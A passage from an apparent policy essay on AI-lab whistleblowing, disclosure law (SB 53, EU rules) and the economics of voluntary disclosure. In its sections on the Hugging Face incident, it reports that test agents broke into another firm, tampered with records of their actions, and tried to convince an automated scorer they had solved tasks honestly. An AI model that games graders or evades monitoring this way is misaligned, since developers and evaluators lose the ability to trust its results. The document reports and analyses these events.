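Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organisation harms everyone. Someone who dislikes a car maker can buy another car and forget about it, but a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before. That is a real reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman warned that it can also become an excuse for not resigning. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, which made them easy to discount.

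### Who exposes wrongdoing

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. No group dominated, but people without a formal duty to look for fraud exposed more cases than some of those who had one.

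Of the employees who reported fraud and whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study also found that financial rewards made employees more likely to report fraud. In health care, where federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap, but a threefold difference is hard to explain without them.

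The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, and financial fraud differs from an unsafe AI test. Fraud usually breaks a clear law and leaves money to recover, from which the government can pay a reward. The government can't fund a reward this way for a warning that prevents an accident, because there is no money to recover.

### When more reports are a good sign

Most warnings never leave the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied about 1.2 million reports that employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, although many reports might seem to be a sign of trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits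 and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

More reports are correlated with fewer scandals, but good management may explain both. Many hotline reports concern personnel disputes rather than technical dangers. Still, the correlation is at least a reason not to treat a large number of complaints as proof of bad conduct.

For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight units of two hospitals with a survey of how well each team worked. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had recorded more. The recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses talked openly about mistakes in units with many recorded errors and feared blame in units with few. Edmondson concluded that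 the better-led teams probably didn't make more errors but were more willing to report them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the sample was small and nobody could observe the true error rates.

An AI company's record of failures is hard to interpret without knowing what share of them staff report. If a company has 100 failures in a year and staff report 20% of them, it counts 20. If it then cuts failures to 60 and staff report half, it counts 30, so reports rise by 50% while failures fall by 40%. The count would also be 30 if failures had instead risen to 150 and staff still reported 20%.

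A board needs a second source of information to tell these cases apart. Suppose staff report 30 failures, and auditors who search independently find 40, including ten that staff had already reported. Staff are then reporting about a quarter of all failures, so the total is around 120. If both groups mostly find the obvious failures, the true number is higher. Even this rough estimate is better than rewarding managers for a falling number of incidents, which discourages reporting.

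### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones because they can no longer be dismissed. Until 2024, OpenAI limited that freedom by asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

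In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried the signatories didn't involve breaking the law.

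The OpenAI affair shows that a company can buy silence, and that it may stop quickly once people find out. But someone first had to refuse to sign without knowing that OpenAI would give way.

### A warning that executives rejected

Escalation can also fail after a warning has reached the right people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October 2026. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

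If this account is right, the earlier warning reached executives, whereas the alert of 27 June never reached the leaders who needed it. The warning also named the gap that OpenAI closed after the break-in. In that case, better escalation rules would not have helped, since the employees had already escalated. They lacked someone to turn to when executives said no, such as a safety committee with a channel of its own. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

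### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

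OpenAI gave only general reasons for dismissing the three researchers. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. OpenAI denied in a public statement that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

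On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they knew of.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
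| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had granted access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; Wang opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suspected that model designs had leaked to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete themselves. Someone who leaks secrets would choose that setting, but so would many security-minded people with nothing to hide. The three deny sharing confidential information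 with outsiders or being the source of a September article in The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But Korbak says that OpenAI put nothing in writing, and a company with a clear case could at least have told the people concerned exactly what they had done. The two accounts could both be partly true if OpenAI found real breaches of its rules but enforced those rules more strictly against people whose outside contacts it disliked.

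Whichever account is true, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves, and their safest response is to say less to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and the rumours around them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an OpenAI research leader replied, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators.

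Nobody has published a measurement of this chilling effect. The three dismissed researchers have an interest in describing it as serious, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it, so a confidential staff survey, repeated over time, would be better evidence than either side's word. There is some evidence of openness from before the dismissals. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and NPR puts the total across the leading companies at more than a thousand. A company can dismiss three people over a disagreement but could hardly dismiss 394, so joint statements are much safer for those who sign them. They are less useful for reporting a specific failure, which perhaps only a handful of people have seen.

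### A resignation and a reply at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned and announced it on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers can see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

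The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any shares would have vested, according to Coxon's interview with Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Leaving then makes a hidden financial motive less likely, although Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

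In the same interview, Coxon said that Anthropic had not, as far as Coxon had seen, compromised safety to stay ahead. Coxon was worried about what competition would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The most widely read warning of the year was therefore a judgement about incentives. It deserves some weight because Coxon had seen two companies from the inside. But unlike the two OpenAI employees' warning about missing monitors, which almost nobody heard about at the time, it did not identify a failure that anyone could correct.

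The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger spoke out without resigning, which was in some ways more informative. A person who resigns may be disappointed or exhausted, whereas Hubinger was responsible for the work in question and described its state against the employer's commercial interest, shortly before its share sale. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, still describe Hubinger as leading research at the company. Edmondson's result applies here too. If employees of one company publicly admit that they have no plan and employees of another say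 nothing, we can't conclude that the second company has one.

Within days of the resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to pause AI development after the resignation. But the Hugging Face incident and the staff petition had already been adding to the pressure for such measures since July, so it is impossible to say how much the resignation contributed.

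Hirschman's warning about the Vietnam officials is relevant to everyone who stayed. If senior researchers regularly say that their work might kill everyone and then go back to work, the public and their own managers may get used to hearing it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate.

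Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. This is the most useful part for a company with OpenAI's problems, because a middle manager can't stop warnings from reaching the board. Anonymity is limited in practice, though. If only four people saw a log, their manager can probably guess which of them reported what was in it.

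The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Outsiders can rarely tell what happened in such cases, so the burden of proof matters. Under SB 53, an employee must show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

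SB 53 protects employees' reports only to listed recipients, and the list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. So even if everything Korbak and Balesni say is true, the act probably did not protect their conversations with METR.

The European Union's rules are broader. Its 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and respond to a report within three months. Workers can also go directly to the authorities, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had other grounds. But most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States, where a European ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce.

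No single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States, and the proposals for AI companies were still proposals in late 2026.

- Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Government employees have had protection under the same standard for decades.
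- In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote.
- The draft Great American AI Act, a much wider bill, has whistleblower provisions of its own.
- The FTC Whistleblower Act, introduced on 9 October 2026, would protect and reward people who report breaches of consumer protection and antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission. It might cover a company that lied to customers about its safety tests, but not one that ran dangerous tests and told customers nothing false.

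Anthropic's employees gained some further protection when the company sold shares to the public in November. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors, and the SEC can pay them a share of large penalties. Employees who know that a safety statement in Anthropic's filings is false are therefore protected if they report it, and may be paid for doing so. Neither the protection nor the payment covers reports of a danger that the filings describe accurately.

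### Dangers that break no law

The table gives the likely position of five kinds of concern, for an employee who works on safety. Courts may read the texts differently.

| Concern | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company broke its published safety framework | Protected | Protected if it also breached the AI Act | Protected if the breach is illegal or creates a specific danger |
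| A model could help someone kill more than 50 people | Protected | Protected if the company neglected a legal duty | Protected |
| Agents under test could break into one firm's systems | Only if the harm could be catastrophic | Protected if the company neglected a legal duty | Probably protected |
| The company lawfully weakened its framework | Probably not | Probably not | Only if a specific danger follows |
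| Companies are racing without a plan for superintelligence | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, as the danger is too general |

The third row matters most in practice. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned the state in June that OpenAI's agents might escape a test would have been protected only if they believed the escape could do that much harm. The actual break-in was serious but seems to have been far below the threshold. Companies can learn from small failures with the least harm, so the act gives the least protection to some of the most useful warnings. Grassley's standard would close much of this gap.

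No proposal would do much for the concerns in the last two rows, and there is a case for leaving them out. Courts can judge whether an employee had good reason to fear a specific danger, but they are badly placed to judge whether a company is moving too fast. If the law protected every strategic disagreement, companies would find it hard to dismiss anyone who had ever criticised a plan. Yet Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings were of this kind, as were many in the 2024 letter. People who give such warnings depend on their employer's tolerance, their own savings or the publicity they can attract.

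A company can offer more protection than the law requires. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker on the production line can pull to stop the whole factory without being punished. They propose that AI companies keep a record of important decisions. An outside supervisor would hold the names of those who objected, while the names of those who overruled a warning would be public. A junior employee could then object with little personal risk, and the executive who went ahead would be held accountable. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI asked for the simpler step of setting clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

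## What companies publish and what they leave out

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger to a manager or the authorities, but not one who tells a journalist. The public therefore learns most of what it knows about AI companies from the companies themselves. The law requires companies to publish some of this information, and they choose to publish the rest. A well-known result in economics suggests that companies will voluntarily publish nearly everything, even information that makes them look bad.

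### Why silence should look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose four companies have tested their models for safety and scored 95, 40, 20 and 10 out of 100. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but none can lie. Customers know the four scores but not which company has which, so they rate every silent company at the average score of the silent companies.

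| Scores still unpublished | Average of the silent group | Who gains by publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95, 40, 20, 10 | 41 | The company with 95 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 23 | The company with 40 |
| 20, 10 | 15 | The company with 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

In the theory economists call unravelling, the best company publishes because customers would otherwise assume it was average. This lowers the average among the companies that are still silent, which gives the next best a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst company is silent and everyone can infer that it is the worst. If this worked in practice, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary.

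The argument that companies will publish their scores voluntarily depends on strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, and companies must be unable to lie. Customers must also know that every company has a score, and must infer that a company that withholds its score has a bad one. The assumptions about customers are the most doubtful for AI.

### Audiences that give silence the benefit of the doubt

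*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the theory in a laboratory. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the secret number.

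In theory, only players with a 1 should stay silent, and the other player should respond to silence by guessing 1. In practice, players usually reported high numbers and often withheld low ones, and guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. If players hide every 1 and 2, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so that is the right guess. A guess of 2.5 rewards the player who hid a 2.

The guessers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after every round. This suggests that people can learn from such feedback, but the public rarely finds out what an AI company has withheld. Customers may use a model for a year without learning whether its developer skipped a test or ran it and didn't publish an unfavourable result.

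Something similar happens outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that these films tended to be worse than average, yet earned more in American cinemas than comparable films shown to critics in advance. Some filmgoers evidently did not infer from the missing reviews that a film was likely to be poor.

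Even a perfectly rational audience can be fooled if some companies have nothing to publish. Suppose customers know that only half of all companies have tested their models. A silent company may be hiding a bad score or may have no score at all. With the same four scores, customers should rate silence at about 33, because most silent companies have not tested and are no worse than average. Companies with scores of 20 and 10 therefore do better by staying silent. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye described this exception in 1985, and it fits AI safety well, since developers differ widely in what they test for.

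### When it pays not to look

A company can also avoid having a score by not running the test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious fault. If it does, the company must report the fault and delay the model to repair it, which costs $100 million. If the company releases the faulty model without testing, outsiders lose $500 million, but the company loses only $30 million on average because the harm may appear late or be hard to trace.

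Testing has an expected cost of $21 million, which covers the test itself and a one-in-five chance of the delay. Not testing has an expected cost of $6 million. The company saves an expected $15 million by not testing, and outsiders bear an expected loss of $100 million.

A heavy fine for concealing a known fault doesn't change this calculation, since a company can't conceal what it doesn't know. The fine makes companies more likely to disclose the faults they find, but gives them less reason to test for faults. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that compulsory disclosure can therefore leave the public worse informed. Companies that are allowed to keep bad results private will run more tests in the hope of good ones, and the public will learn some of what they find.

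The problem is solved if everyone treats an untested model as one that has failed. Skipping the test then costs a company a certain $100 million in delay, while testing has an expected cost of $21 million. OpenAI has sometimes applied this rule to itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, records that it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

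The same framework is much looser about harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. It has three tiers of risk for every other danger it covers but none for this one. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That could well be right, but it means the company will have no test result to publish when it releases a model.

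Most ignorance in AI companies is probably not deliberate. The companies have good reasons to test their models, including their own staff's concerns and the damage a public failure would do. But a company can't disclose information it doesn't have, whether it avoided that information or just neglected to collect it. For example, the monitors that did not run on OpenAI's hacking tests in the summer of 2026 produced no alerts to report.

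### What the law makes companies publish

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on what frontier developers must disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU has a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed it, but Meta refused.

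| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary; the EU has been able to enforce the duties behind it since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
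| What only the authorities see | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; periodic risk reports | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

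SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. This supports the assumption that companies can't lie, at least where the state can find out. The act does much less to counter a company's incentive not to look for risks. A large developer must describe in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risks and then follow that description, but it largely chooses the tests itself.

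Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore at least know that something is missing. Under the theory, this is much better than a hidden omission, because sceptical readers can see where to ask questions.

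The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would have to fit the exception. The agents did tamper with records of their actions, but mainly to fool an automated scorer and during a hacking test, so a lawyer could argue either way. Because California keeps these reports confidential, outsiders would not necessarily know whether OpenAI had filed one. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of all the reports, without naming companies.

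Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators weakened the state's AI safety bill after the technology industry lobbied them, dropping provisions on safety and liability. The state may now add some duties back. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. These changes could include wider incident reporting. Moses points out that developers write most of what the current law makes public.

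### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure openness across the industry. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data or how people use their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues covered 13 companies in the third edition, from December 2025.

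| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened after release. Part of the 18-point fall since 2024 comes from the researchers adding harder indicators and scoring Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores are therefore better evidence that openness is low than that it has declined by that much.

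The ranking is hard to reconcile with unravelling. If customers punished companies for not disclosing, IBM's rivals should have had to match its openness. Yet the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that a middling score is enough to avoid embarrassment, and that companies gain little by doing better. The index also gives no extra weight to the disclosures that matter most for safety, so a company could score well and still hide an important failure.

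One of the largest gaps is in what companies disclose about the models they use internally, which write code for later models, generate training data and run tests. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should report about this use. California, for example, requires companies to summarise their risk assessments, but a company could do so without mentioning how many hours its agents work unsupervised.

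Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four areas.

- On capabilities, they would ask how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and what share of computing power goes to running them.
- On usage, they want to know how long models work without human direction, and what proportion of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Under safety measures, a company would say whether it has deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors.
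- The governance questions cover who can use the models, which uses are forbidden, and what staff plan to do if a model behaves worryingly.

Some of these questions have short numerical answers, which makes evasion easier to spot. If a company reports that experts review 80% of such changes, and six months later reports 30%, outsiders learn something important without the company revealing any secrets. They would probably learn less from a general statement about the value of human oversight.

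There are also good reasons to keep some answers private. Details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, get past them. News that one company has shifted much of its computing power to automated research could push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also suggest a short delay before publication when timing is sensitive.

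Their remaining argument is weaker. They accept that a company may be embarrassed if outsiders find its practices alarming, but say that disclosure still benefits the company because it can then fix problems before they become serious. That is true if the company would have suffered most of the harm. In the example of the $1 million test, most of the harm fell on others, so the company was better off not knowing.

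### What OpenAI's incident report leaves out

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published far more than the law clearly required. Its 37-page report of 26 August ends with a detailed timeline and is the main reason anyone outside the company knows about the missed warnings in May and June. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would have left the warnings out.

Some omissions are easy to spot because other people published the equivalent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer a question about them. The hacking test comes with standard instructions, but companies can change them, so without the exact wording outsiders can't tell how far the agents departed from what OpenAI had asked them to do.

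OpenAI also left out code and the agents' actual messages. It gave only a hypothetical example of a message, although its staff had shown real ones at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's report, published in July, was slightly shorter but included both code and evidence from its systems.

The missing messages matter because they show what the agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could convince it they had solved the tasks honestly. Journalists had commonly assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers. A developer who believed that might just hide the answers better. METR and Redwood's explanation points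 to a problem with how the models respond to being graded, which hiding the answers would not fix.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, a reasonable place to start because the agents did most of their damage that week. But those dates exclude the decision of 27 June to let a test continue and the four days after Hugging Face's disclosure in which OpenAI failed to make the connection. The outside investigators could therefore examine the models' conduct in detail but little of the staff's.

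Companies may find it easier to be open about their models than about their managers. A strange message from an AI agent is interesting and doesn't embarrass any particular person, while a record of who dismissed a warning could end a career or help someone sue. Protecting junior staff from blame is a legitimate reason for discretion. Safety investigators in other industries often leave out names but still explain what people knew and why their choices seemed sensible at the time. OpenAI could have given the same kind of explanation without identifying anyone.

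### Annual reports on a company's mission

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general to publish a separate annual report on its progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that the first report was due soon and had not yet appeared. It listed eight subjects the report should cover, most of them about who controls whom.

OpenAI must consider only its mission in decisions about "safety and security", but it has never publicly explained how it interprets those words. It has also not published the document in which the nonprofit's board set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish it, and to disclose when the committee has delayed models, what staff and money it has, and when it heard about the incidents that led to the break-in. None of this would help a competitor build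 a better model, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it.

Anthropic published a comparable document, its Public Benefit Report, in 2026. In the foreword to Anthropic (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith," and promises a new edition every year. An annual public report is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation, which only has to send its shareholders a statement every two years. The report measures progress on five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

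Any such report is limited because the company chooses what counts as success. Amodei's foreword describes help with an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security staff found using Anthropic's model, Claude. These are real benefits, but they don't help a reader judge whether Anthropic took too much risk to achieve them. The trust's commentary is potentially more useful because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. It would be most useful if it described a disagreement.

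### How Anthropic's trust agreement became public

For three years, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was an example of selective disclosure. Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, and its outside lawyers explained the design a month later in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Neither published the trust agreement, which sets out what the trustees can do and who can overrule them. Critics needed this document, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details.

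Under the theory of unravelling, readers should have assumed the worst about the missing terms. A few did, but Anthropic kept citing the trust as a reason for confidence, and it still hired staff, won customers and raised money without disclosing them. No law required Anthropic to say more, and the trust did not have to make any public filings, as loops pointed out on 7 October 2026.

Anthropic's sale of shares changed this. The company had submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026, but American rules let companies keep such drafts confidential at first. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that executives had been meeting investors to gauge their interest while the trust's provisions remained undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the statement publicly,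 and Rijo found the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among its 33 exhibits.

They appear under number 99, which the SEC's rules reserve for additional documents a company may wish to file, so the law may not have strictly required Anthropic to publish them. But a company that sells shares is liable for misleading investors, and describing control of the board accurately would have been hard without the agreement. Investors also behave much more like the customers in Grossman and Milgrom's theory than the general public does. They are about to spend a lot of money, they employ lawyers to look for gaps, and they can offer a lower price if they don't like what is missing.

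The company also had to change how it presented the trust, which it had described to the public in 2023 as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still describes it that way, but also has a section on the risks that the governance structure poses to shareholders. The two descriptions are consistent, since a trust that could never cost investors anything would be no safeguard, and readers can learn more from both than from either alone.

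But investors and the public need somewhat different information. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of its contracts with suppliers, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. The SEC allows this for information that a company treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Those targets are among the most important numbers in the filing for someone who wants to know how much a safety delay would cost Anthropic.

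Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Listed companies answer investors' questions partly because the law requires it and partly because they want to be trusted. The history of the trust agreement supports this view, since the share sale achieved within weeks what critics had failed to achieve in years. The same could happen at OpenAI, which was reportedly planning a share sale for 2027 or sooner.

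### Compliance on paper

Publishing a document is easier than changing how people work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep them separate from their daily work. A school may have an evaluation policy that no teacher reads, but the policy still helps the school because parents and officials take it as a sign of good management.

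Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. American employers responded to vague civil rights laws in the 1960s and 1970s by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These were visible and fairly cheap, and their effect on hiring varied a lot. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether the offices and procedures worked. In effect, the employers had helped to define what compliance meant. Edelman thought some of the offices were more than empty gestures, because some of the people hired to run them took the job seriously and pushed for change.

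AI safety laws could lead to the same process. SB 53 requires a framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework says. If every developer writes a similar document, regulators and courts may come to regard writing one as what a responsible company does, whether or not these documents prevent accidents.

A disclosure law can also fail because few companies disclose anything, as happened with New York City's law on hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits for only 18 of them, fewer than 5%.

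The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no such tool and one that ignores the law look identical from outside, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". The untested companies in Dye's theory create the same problem, because some companies have an innocent reason for silence and guilty ones can stay silent and pass for them.

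Employers also had a reason to take advantage of this. The law doesn't forbid tools that produce biased results, but a published audit that shows bias could help a rejected candidate sue under other laws. The city also didn't look very hard for violations. When New York State's comptroller reviewed enforcement in 2025, the city agency had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

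The law would have been more effective if it had required every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it used no such tool, because posting nothing would then have been a violation. SB 53 is better designed in this respect. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, and there are few enough of these developers that anyone can check whether each has done so.

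### OpenAI's two frameworks

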